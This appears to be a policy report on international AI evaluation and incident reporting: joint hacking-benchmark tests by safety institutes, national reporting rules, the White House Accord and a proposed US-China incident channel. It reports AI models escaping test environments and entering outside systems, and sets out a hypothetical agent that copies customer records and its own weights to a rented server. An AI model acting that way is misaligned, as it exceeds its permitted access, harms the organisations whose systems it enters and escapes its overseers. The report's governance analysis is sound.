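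### Which settings changed the hacking scores

UK AISI led the other half of the exercise, on cybersecurity. Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open models, labelled E and F, hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. They used 40 professional-level puzzles from Cybench and 79 easier ones from InterCode, and normally allowed ten attempts at each. The United States was not listed as a participant, but the Cybench software came from CAISI.

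With the standard prompt, Model E solved about two-thirds of the InterCode puzzles and Model F solved just over half. Both solved around one in ten on Cybench. The choice of puzzles therefore affected the scores more than anything else. The three institutes then changed one setting at a time to see what else mattered.

Temperature controls how random a model's output is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried many more approaches, but its average InterCode score fell by 39 per cent. Model F's scores changed much less, possibly because other settings were already limiting its randomness. In the Singapore-led half of the exercise, South Korea varied the temperature for a different agent and found no significant effect. So two institutes can't make a comparison fair simply by agreeing on one temperature for every model.

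Doubling the agents' token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra solutions, because Model E tended to use up its allowance repeating ideas that had already failed. Removing a tool affected scores less than might be expected, because the agents found ways to work without it. On InterCode, however, the agents used 13 and 120 times as many tokens after losing the tool for running Python code, an increase that the scores alone would not show.

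Faults in the test environment were more serious. Seah and colleagues found signs of them in 13 per cent of Model E's failed InterCode attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. In one puzzle, the agent was instructed to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Anyone who saw only the final score might have concluded the agent was bad at hacking. In a test for dangerous abilities, underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it, because the model looks safer than it is.

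The reporting also contained a minor error. The detailed results show that Model E's performance fell as temperature rose, but the summary of findings attributes the fall to Model F, and UK AISI's web page repeats the error. Readers can catch it by checking the full results, but they could not have done so with only a redacted summary.

### From joint tests to written guidance

More recently, the Network has mostly produced guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the members' July 2026 meeting in Seoul, does not mention a fourth exercise. It reports that the members have finished their first best-practice document and plan more guidance, particularly on agents.

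The groundwork came from San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points on which the members agreed:

- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should choose between measuring a model's best performance and its ordinary performance, and set up the test accordingly.
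- They should check the quality of their results even when money is short.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
- They should write headline findings that non-specialists can understand.
- They should include estimates of uncertainty and design tests that reflect real use.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

Few scientists in any field would object to these, and Abiri might see them as another set of minimum pledges. *Best Practice*, the July document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is more demanding. It is for third-party evaluators, who test models that others have built, and covers tests that software or another model can mark automatically.

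**Objective.** The evaluator first writes down why the test is needed, for instance to compare several models or to find out whether one could help criminals carry out cyberattacks. The evaluator then precisely defines the ability to be tested, such as answering graduate-level science questions, and explains why the chosen test would measure that ability and not something else.

**Choice of test.** The evaluator then surveys the public benchmarks, reads some of the questions and rejects any benchmark that is too easy or too hard to separate the models. The evaluator is also cautious about questions that a model may have seen in training. GSM8K would probably be rejected today. Without a human score on the same test, it is hard to know whether 10 per cent is good or bad.

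The Network says that every model's answers should be marked by the same rules, but the prompts may differ if the aim is to find out the best each model can do. This distinction would have helped in the pilot. To keep the tailoring of prompts from turning into coaching, the evaluator divides the questions into three separate groups. Perhaps two to five questions are for early experiments, about 70 to 80 per cent are for refining prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent stay untouched until the final, reported run. Refining prompts on the same questions used for the final score is like letting a class practise on the actual exam paper, and the Network calls it one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

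The evaluator should also start with small trial runs, run each question several times, keep complete logs, and record the model version, provider and exact code. Providers can offer the same model in different forms, some compressed or badly configured, so two institutes may not be testing the same system even when the model name matches.

When analysing results, evaluators should read the transcripts, especially those of failed or strange runs, and compare any automated judge's marks with human marks on a sample of answers. They should look for cheating, such as searching for the answers online, and for signs that a model recognised the test. They should also report the uncertainty in their scores.

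The document is least useful on reporting. It has no chapter on the subject, and its scope excludes the interpretation of results, as well as tests of safeguards, agents and a model's tendency to behave in certain ways. The San Diego points give some general advice on how to write up a test, but the members have not agreed what score would indicate that a model is dangerous, or how a government should respond to one. Washington, Brussels and Beijing would be most likely to disagree on those questions.

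### How much of it is American

CAISI published its own draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2), on 30 January 2026, before either of the Network's texts. Public comments were due by 31 March. The draft has sections on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, so it includes the part the Network left out. It also covers agents as well as models. Both sets of guidance are voluntary.

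The Network refers readers to the American draft throughout and acknowledges it as a guide for its three principles of test design: comparability, realism and control of costs. The Network adds more detailed advice for third-party evaluators, particularly on how to bring out a model's full abilities. NIST said that the San Diego consensus reflected much of CAISI's existing work. Washington can probably stay involved more easily because the shared methods are largely its own and create no authority over American companies. The American influence may also make the methods harder for Beijing to accept.

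In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study the reliability of AI agents criticized the American draft, arguing that accuracy is too narrow an objective. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten may still be unsuitable for a job if nobody can predict when it will fail.

The shared methods are also moving closer to regulation, and so to the contest over formal standards. The Network points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

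### The unanswered question of what to share

Members left the San Diego meeting with five questions unsettled: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what to prioritise when resources are short, what information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it. By July 2026, individual institutes had published answers to three of them, but these are national contributions that the members have not jointly agreed on. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems under realistic conditions. France recommended starting from the decision a test is meant to inform, and running cheap tests before expensive ones.

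Canada's answer matters most for rivals, because under it governments would be most secretive about the tests with the highest stakes. Canada favours being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would withhold sensitive material, including details of successful jailbreaks and test questions about chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats.

The pilot shows why that is a problem. The three institutes could trace the error in Singapore's score because they trusted one another enough to exchange complete logs, the model was public and the subject was school mathematics. An institute that received only the score could not have known whether 89.9 or 96.2 was correct. If the model were secret, exchanging logs would involve the transparency–security trade-off, and a rival could also use the model's answers for distillation. If the subject were biological weapons,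 the logs might themselves be dangerous.

The agent exercise went slightly further because one of its models was closed, so its developer had not released the parameters. Testers can examine such a model by sending it prompts, as customers do. But none of the three exercises involved a model that a developer was keeping for its own use, or a government that might have wanted to mislead the others. The United States does examine Chinese models, a task that NIST (2026) lists among its duties under the American AI Action Plan, but it does not do so jointly with Chinese testers.

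Rivals could begin with something much easier, such as repeating the Mandarin tests from the language exercise. The exercise's prompts are public, as is Moonshot, the Singaporean software that ran them, and anyone can download both models. Singapore and Australia have each run the Mandarin tests already. A Chinese institute could run them too, publish its logs and invite the others to explain any differences. It could do this without exposing secrets or joining the Network.

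## What do developers and states report, to whom, and do they comply?

Governments cannot jointly test a model they have no access to, so they depend on reports to learn about it. They also need reports to learn when something goes wrong inside a company.

Developers and governments make four kinds of report. In a safety policy, a developer explains in advance which dangerous abilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Test results describe one model, usually in a document called a model card or system card. Incident notices report that something has gone wrong. The fourth kind is one government telling another what it has learned. A rival power can read whatever a company publishes, but it can learn anything else only if the company's government knows it and passes it on.

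### Who receives the reports

| Scheme | What developers report | Who receives it | What the public sees | If a report is missing or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima Process framework, 2025 | Answers to questions about risk management | The OECD | The answers | No penalty |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | A safety policy and how the firm applies it | Everyone, with more detail for trusted governments | The policy, minus sensitive parts | No penalty |
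| EU AI Act and code of practice | A safety policy, a report on each of the most capable models, serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Summaries at most | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | A safety policy, a report on each new frontier model, critical safety incidents | Everyone for the first two, the state's emergency office for incidents | The policy, the model report and a yearly anonymised summary of incidents | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
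| China's filing and incident rules | A safety assessment before launch, serious cybersecurity incidents | The Cyberspace Administration | A list of approved services | The service may not launch; penalties for hiding or delaying an incident report |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Results of internal and external audits | A committee of the company's own board | Nothing compulsory | No penalty |
| US pre-release access, 2026 | The model itself, up to 30 days early | The federal government | Nothing compulsory | No formal penalty |

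California, the EU and China run the three legally binding schemes, and under each, developers send their most sensitive reports to a single regulator. The international schemes are voluntary. They produce the least sensitive information because companies leave sensitive details out of answers they expect competitors to read.

The EU could fine a developer with worldwide turnover of $10 billion up to $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. But a fine for a false report matters only if someone can detect the falsehood. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model and test it. California relies more on insiders, and SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers. The OECD publishes companies' answers side by side, which helps readers notice when one firm omits something another describes, but gives them no way to check either answer.

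### Who pledged and who published

Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety policy before the Paris summit in February 2025, setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. METR, an American research group that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies at the end of 2025. That left eight of the 20 signatories without one, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI).

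Other schemes attracted even fewer Chinese firms. The European Commission's first list of signatories to its code of practice, in August 2025, named 26 companies, none of them Chinese. The American company Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Twenty organisations answered the Hiroshima questions in the first round, but that is a G7 process, and China is not a member.

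Chinese developers also make pledges at home. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a safety commitment that China's AI industry alliance organised among Chinese companies. It also cites a risk management framework, which reached its second version in July 2026, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI. A count of Seoul signatories therefore understates how much Chinese developers have written down, though it is a fairer measure of how much they have promised to foreigners.

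Publishing a policy also demands little of a developer. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers, including DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. It found that only three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantial testing for abilities that could help with biological or cyber terrorism.

Mengesha examines the policies of those three companies. The policies set clear internal triggers, such as Anthropic moving a model to a higher safety level or OpenAI classing a risk as "High" or "Critical". The companies also promise to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, and they name who decides. But they have no plan for what to do after prevention has failed. Each policy deals with one hazard at a time and doesn't extend beyond the company. It would give little guidance if a model copied itself to an outside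 computer but then failed to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it was.

Mengesha also notes a clause that lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes the same capability threshold without them. Anthropic was honest to publish the clause, but the clause makes its safety policy depend on what its least careful competitor does, and that competitor may be in a country whose firms publish less.

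Mengesha argues that firms have a financial reason to leave such gaps. A company that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit. A precise public trigger also weakens the company's bargaining position in later negotiations with regulators.

### Test results that regulators could not easily compare

A safety policy is a developer's promise about future models, and readers need test results to check whether the developer kept it. Under voluntary schemes, those results can arrive late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first model card for it about three weeks later. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their report on a new frontier model by the time they release it. In the EU, developers send the fuller report confidentially to the AI Office.

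Chinese developers must file before they offer a generative AI service to the public. Under a 2024 Chinese technical specification, they must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Most of these risks concern a chatbot's output, such as political content, discrimination or infringement of someone's rights. European and Californian reports concentrate on whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, so if China and the EU exchanged files, the two sets would mostly cover different risks.

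Washington has taken another approach, asking developers for the model and doing the testing itself. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that President Trump's June order went further by telling a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, to design a framework for early access.

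Officials reportedly finished that framework, which covers frontier models, in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether they withheld it for national security reasons. Chris McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling" and argued that rules for such an important technology should be public and mandatory.

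"Voluntary" may also overstate how much choice a developer has. Fortune reports that in June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before the models returned. The June controls give developers a strong reason to cooperate in August, whatever the framework says about penalties.

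It may be sensible to keep the test questions secret, but keeping the rules secret is harder to defend. Another government cannot copy a reporting norm it has never read, and a rival cannot tell whether the United States holds its own companies to a stricter or looser standard.

### The White House Accord

Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control they accepted.

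1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
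4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards and good practice. The testing is fairly broad, and it includes an outside auditor, which many safety policies do not. But the reports from all four layers go no further than the companies' boards, so neither the US government nor any other government receives them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the Accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results.

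Trump described the pact as morally binding and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also cites a New York Times report from the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI lacked someone outside the company to receive the warnings. The Accord's outside auditor might fill that role if the board listens to the auditor.

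Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a formal model to ask how much such audits could achieve. Three developers divide their compute between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The first to reach the goal has the best chance of winning a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. At the start, each uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability and 5 per cent for safety, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

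In Gan's model, if audits push every developer to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the probability of catastrophe falls to 53.6 per cent. The fall is limited because developers also raise their capability research to 75 per cent, taking the compute from customers. With the same safety share and a common limit on capability research, the probability would be 4.1 per cent. Gan also models audits that make safety research more productive, and finds that developers offset 26 to 34 per cent of the gain by racing faster.

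These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent is a judgement borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not model how well monitoring or board oversight works. An audit that caught a company concealing a dangerous failure could matter more than the model suggests. The more reliable lesson is that an agreement about checking sets no limit on speed, and competitors may use any extra safety to go faster.

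### One incident under three sets of rules

The Accord's clause about hacking followed a series of incidents. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. These cases are public because the companies chose to disclose them.

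Suppose a developer is testing an agent on a Monday morning. The agent escapes from the test environment, copies the records of two million of the developer's customers, and sends them and its own weights (its trained parameters) to a rented server. Nobody is hurt. The developer discovers this at noon.

A Chinese developer would have four hours to report this incident. Under cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025, ordinary network operators have that long to report a "relatively major" incident to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration, and a leak affecting more than a million people qualifies. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The duty to report would come from the leak of customer records, not from the model's behaviour. If the agent had taken only its own weights, the developer might have argued that the incident fell below the threshold.

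In Europe, the code of practice treats the escape of a model's weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and gives developers that follow the code five days to send a first report to the AI Office. The deadline is two days for an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Privacy regulators would probably hear about an escape sooner, since European data protection law normally allows 72 hours, but they would ask about the customers' data.

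A Californian developer might not have to report the escape. SB 53 counts stolen weights or loss of control as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Otherwise, the escape could be reportable only if the agent deceived its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The company would then have 15 days to tell the California Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger.

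A federal bill could close this gap. Its July 2026 text (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) uses much of the same language as California's law but drops the requirement of death or injury, so theft of model weights or loss of control would count even if no one was killed or injured.

| Developer | Deadline | First official recipient | What sets off the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Monday, 4 p.m. | Provincial cyberspace office | The customer records |
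| Follows the EU code | Saturday | AI Office | The escape of the weights |
| Californian | Two weeks later, or never | State emergency office | Deception that raises the risk of catastrophe |

The three systems are hard to rank because the one with the shortest deadline is the least concerned with the AI itself. For rival powers, it matters more where the reports go next. California's emergency office may pass a report to the federal government, and the Chinese provincial office reports to Beijing. None of these rules requires anyone to warn a foreign government, even if the rented server is in that country and the escaped model is still running on it.

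### How many states have reporting systems

The World Internet Conference's experts assessed how ready 24 countries were to deal with frontier AI risks, using public evidence up to the end of August 2026. They graded each country from S (the best) to D on 22 criteria and counted an S or A as a "relatively stable" arrangement. The programme has the same Chinese and Cambridge leadership as the UN-centred plan from 2025.

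To earn an A for incident reporting, a country needs an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report them and at least one published record since 2024 of officials handling a specific case. Only about a quarter of the countries earned an A or better. More than 40 per cent earned one for requiring developers to disclose information, and a similar share for independent verification.

States also send each other few reports. More than half of the countries had stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies and sharing evaluation protocols, but fewer than 30 per cent had them for sending risk information across borders, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

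Under this grading, a country with an AI incident hotline that nobody has ever used earns a B, while one that has publicly dealt with a real incident but has no formal system may get only a C. France, Germany and Italy all receive credit for the same EU laws. US state laws also count, so a California rule can raise the American grade. The experts treated missing public evidence as a "no", which is fair for published laws but less so for warnings between intelligence agencies, which are seldom public.

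The proposed remedy is modest and would not require a new institution. Countries would describe incidents and near misses using common fields, name specialist contacts, agree in advance on when to escalate and how fast to reply, and practise together. This would have helped in the hypothetical incident, where officials in China and California would have received reports about two different things.

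### The cryptography findings

In December 2026, a real case tested how information is shared when it is both dangerous and useful. While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography scrambles messages and payments so that only the intended recipient can read them. A weakness in it affects everyone, including China.

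In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies say they promptly told the US government about the weaknesses they had found and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They advised the public to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. The post-quantum standards that the US government has adopted do not share the weaknesses.

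By then the news had been coming out in pieces for several days. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reconstruct the week:

- On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the newer, post-quantum methods. This was a separate finding, and outside cryptographers judged it impractical.
- On Wednesday the NSA called for an immediate acceleration of the move to those newer methods, citing private disclosures by AI companies. Eight large technology companies supported the call. Other official advice the same day denied that there was any "immediate and widespread threat".
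- On Saturday the two companies finally confirmed what they had found.

On Thursday, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms now in use. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

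This is good evidence of sharing between allies, because one government sent a warning and another confirmed receiving it. The warning went through an old intelligence relationship, and none of the AI reporting schemes seems to have been needed. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, cited the White House Accord when he called on frontier developers to act responsibly. But the Accord's four layers concern audits and boards, so he was appealing to its general aim more than to any duty in its text.

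Neither the companies' statement nor the accounts by Caputo and colleagues and by Martin mention any notice to China. Washington could have told Beijing privately, perhaps through the dialogue on AI that the two governments have begun, but it also had reasons not to. If it named a weakened algorithm, Chinese engineers would know what to repair, and Chinese hackers would know where to look. An intelligence agency that knows of a flaw in a rival's encryption may prefer that the rival not fix it. Even the discovery dates could help a competitor work out how fast American models are improving.

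China's rules similarly favour the home government. Since 2021, companies that learn of a security flaw in their network products have had two days to report it to the industry ministry, and nobody may disclose an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. The rules cover products and not the mathematics they rely on, but the Chinese government would probably still object if a Chinese laboratory made a discovery like Anthropic's and told the US government first.

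It may not be long before one does. On 30 November, researchers at Finnish and Chinese universities credited Chinese AI models with helping them find 63 weaknesses in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. They rated 25 of these as critical, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). They reported their work openly in the same week that the American companies were withholding theirs. The two sets of findings are different, and openness is safer for some flaws than for others. But the American companies acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs", so withholding a method probably gives defenders some time but does not permanently keep a rival from discovering it.

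The public part of the warning was still useful to China, since a bank in Shanghai can replace old encryption as readily as one in New York. But Chinese officials could not tell from it how urgent the problem was. Caputo and colleagues report that the mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the severity of the threat while the price of Bitcoin plunged, and a US official eventually told people not to hoard food.

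## What have the United States and China agreed to exchange?

The United States and China agreed to build a channel for warnings about AI. Ten weeks later, when two American companies found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, neither government had explained how the channel would work or whether it was running. The United States did have an established way to tell the United Kingdom about the weaknesses.

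In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel. The American side says they also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither government has announced an agreement to exchange test methods or results, though the American who leads the talks has said he expects to exchange methods.

### From Geneva to Beijing

The official talks originated in a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. The first session followed in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the two delegations had different purposes. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. China sent its agencies for science, planning,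 industry and the internet to support its diplomats. It seemed to value the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks.

The Geneva talks ended without an announced agreement. An analyst quoted by China Daily thought the talks could reduce misunderstandings, but complained that American efforts to contain China's AI industry made the talks harder. Six days before the talks, members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill to restrict exports of American AI systems.

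The two governments then held no official AI dialogue for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls the gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving and how many incidents had involved frontier systems. She is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 ended the silence. On 14 May the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Five days later, a Chinese spokesman confirmed that the leaders had agreed to government talks on AI but did not mention a protocol, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Liu (2026), who studies China at the Council on Foreign Relations,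 found that the two governments' accounts differed similarly across the whole summit. Both claimed to have achieved stability, but Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

### New York and Washington

On 20 September, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a line of communication, not a treaty. Greer said the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen that issue. Li called the talks "not bad", but Chinese officials did not say whether they accepted the proposal.

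China's Commerce Ministry later described this meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* named He and Bessent as the leads. Tariff negotiators had taken over from the diplomats and security officials who held the talks in Geneva. These negotiators meet often and have their leaders' attention, which helps. But a breakdown in the trade talks could now stop the AI talks too, and the tariff truce was due to expire on 10 November.

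At their September summit, Trump and Xi created an AI dialogue and an incident channel and extended the tariff truce by two months, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Just before Xi arrived at the White House on 24 September, Trump posted that "super intelligence", his new name for AI, would be a big topic, but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). The two governments published their accounts of the summit on 25 and 26 September.

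### Where the two accounts differ

The table covers the September summit, a speech Bessent gave on 10 November and the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | "SI Dialogue", next exchange "by" November | "AI Dialogue", next exchange "in" November | Both governments announced it |
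| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Both governments announced it, without details |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent expects it | Not in the public summary | A hope |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent says the leaders agreed on it | Xi called for keeping AI under human control | One side reports an agreement |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes September texts from the White House and the Chinese government that match almost word for word on the dialogue and the channel, except in what they call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it super intelligence, but the Chinese government continued to write "AI".

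Trump uses "SI" as a new label for AI, but researchers have long used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who took the word in the researchers' sense could decide that a runaway coding agent was not an SI incident and need not be reported. The two governments will have to define an incident anyway, and a definition that did not depend on either term would be safer.

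The United States had also wanted more than it got. Before the New York talks, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that American officials planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Asia Times (2026) had predicted that protecting intellectual property would be near the top of the summit agenda. The two governments' published sentences on the dialogue and the channel mention none of these topics. Officials may still discuss them, since "risks and benefits" could cover them all.

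### What Bessent expects

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in his November speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Reuters report carried in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange practices for keeping human judgement in command, but said they had already agreed to establish the incident channel.

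In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a summary above the same Reuters report stated that the dialogue "will share testing methods". Bessent had said only that he expected it to do so, and China's public summary of the planned dialogue did not list testing.

Even if the exchange of "best practices" happens, it could consist of documents that are already public, such as CAISI's draft guidance on benchmarks and China's specification for test questions. Comparing cases in which a test failed to catch a dangerous ability would be more useful, but it would show each side where the other's checks are weak.

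The phrase "before their release" raises a problem for Washington in particular, because officials would have to decide whether to show Beijing a testing framework they have not shown the American public.

### Humans in military decisions

The agreement on military decisions came out of the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent described it on American television the day after the meeting. He counted it among the main achievements of Trump's trip and said competition over AI would not affect the agreement.

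His wording varied within the interview. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and later that no major operation should begin without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the later ones might cover only the decision to start an attack, and software could then pick thousands of targets.

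"Involved" is also vague, since it could describe both an officer who spends an hour examining the evidence for a strike and one who has ten seconds to approve a recommendation on a screen. Bessent did not say how either country would check what the other's officers were doing, and checking from outside would be very hard.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting only partly supports his claim. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the ministry wrote that Xi had called on both countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. It said Trump had called for cooperation on super intelligence, but described no specific safety mechanism that the leaders had agreed on. Xi's general principle is compatible with Bessent's account but falls well short of a rule for armed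 forces.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower promise. They affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. If Bessent is right, the Shenzhen agreement extends that principle well beyond nuclear weapons. Until Beijing confirms it in similar words, the Shenzhen agreement is best treated as one government's report of a conversation.

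### What a working incident channel needs

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent described the channel as a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. The article also mentions an incident that shows why this might matter. In June 2026, during internal training and testing at OpenAI, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

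Suppose the model had entered a server at China's health ministry instead. Chinese security staff would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers and might reasonably have taken it for espionage. A prompt message from Washington could have explained that it was an accident. The two governments would need to settle several things in advance for one to send such a message and the other to believe it.

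The two countries would first need to agree on a threshold for alerts. Nobody was hurt in the Australian case and apparently no private records leaked, so officials might disagree about whether it was serious. Bessent's proposed test, whether an incident counts as a national security event, leaves each government to judge for itself. A very low threshold would produce more alerts than staff could handle, while a very high one would exclude the near misses they could learn the most from.

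The two governments also have to decide which events meet the threshold. If criminals downloaded a Chinese model, altered it and used it to attack a bank, it is unclear whether Beijing would have to report that as an incident involving one of its models. The December cryptography findings might not qualify either, because the companies had discovered a weakness but nothing had yet gone wrong.

The line also needs named staff. Bessent and He lead the talks, but neither is likely to answer a technical message overnight. Someone on duty has to understand the report and know who can shut down a server or call the developer. That person might work at CAISI or the National Security Agency in Washington, and in Beijing at the Cyberspace Administration, which already receives domestic incident reports. If each government chose an office with no real counterpart on the other side, messages could sit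 unread while officials worked out who should handle them.

Authentication matters more for this line than for most, because AI can imitate a voice or an official's writing. A model that has broken into a government network might send a false message from a genuine account. The two sides could exchange encryption keys in person and confirm every alert over a second line. Given the December findings, they would also be wise to use newer, post-quantum encryption.

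A first alert can be short. It could include what kind of system is involved, when the incident began, which networks the system has reached, whether it is still running, whether the sender believes the incident was an accident, and whom to call. The recipient could act on this information without learning exactly how the model got in, the detail the sender would most want to keep secret.

The governments would then need to agree on a reply time, perhaps a few minutes to acknowledge an alert and a few hours to answer it properly. But a fast line between them is of little use if the sending government learns of the incident late. California's law might not require a developer to report an escape, so the US government could have nothing to send.

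A rule on how the recipient may use the information is probably the hardest to agree on. If Beijing admits that a Chinese model has escaped, Washington could cite the admission as a reason to ban Chinese models. If Washington describes the flaw that an American model exploited, Chinese hackers could exploit it too. Each side might promise not to use alerts for sanctions, propaganda or attacks, but it would have trouble proving that the other had broken the promise. Without such a rule, officials will be tempted to send alerts late and include as little information as they can.

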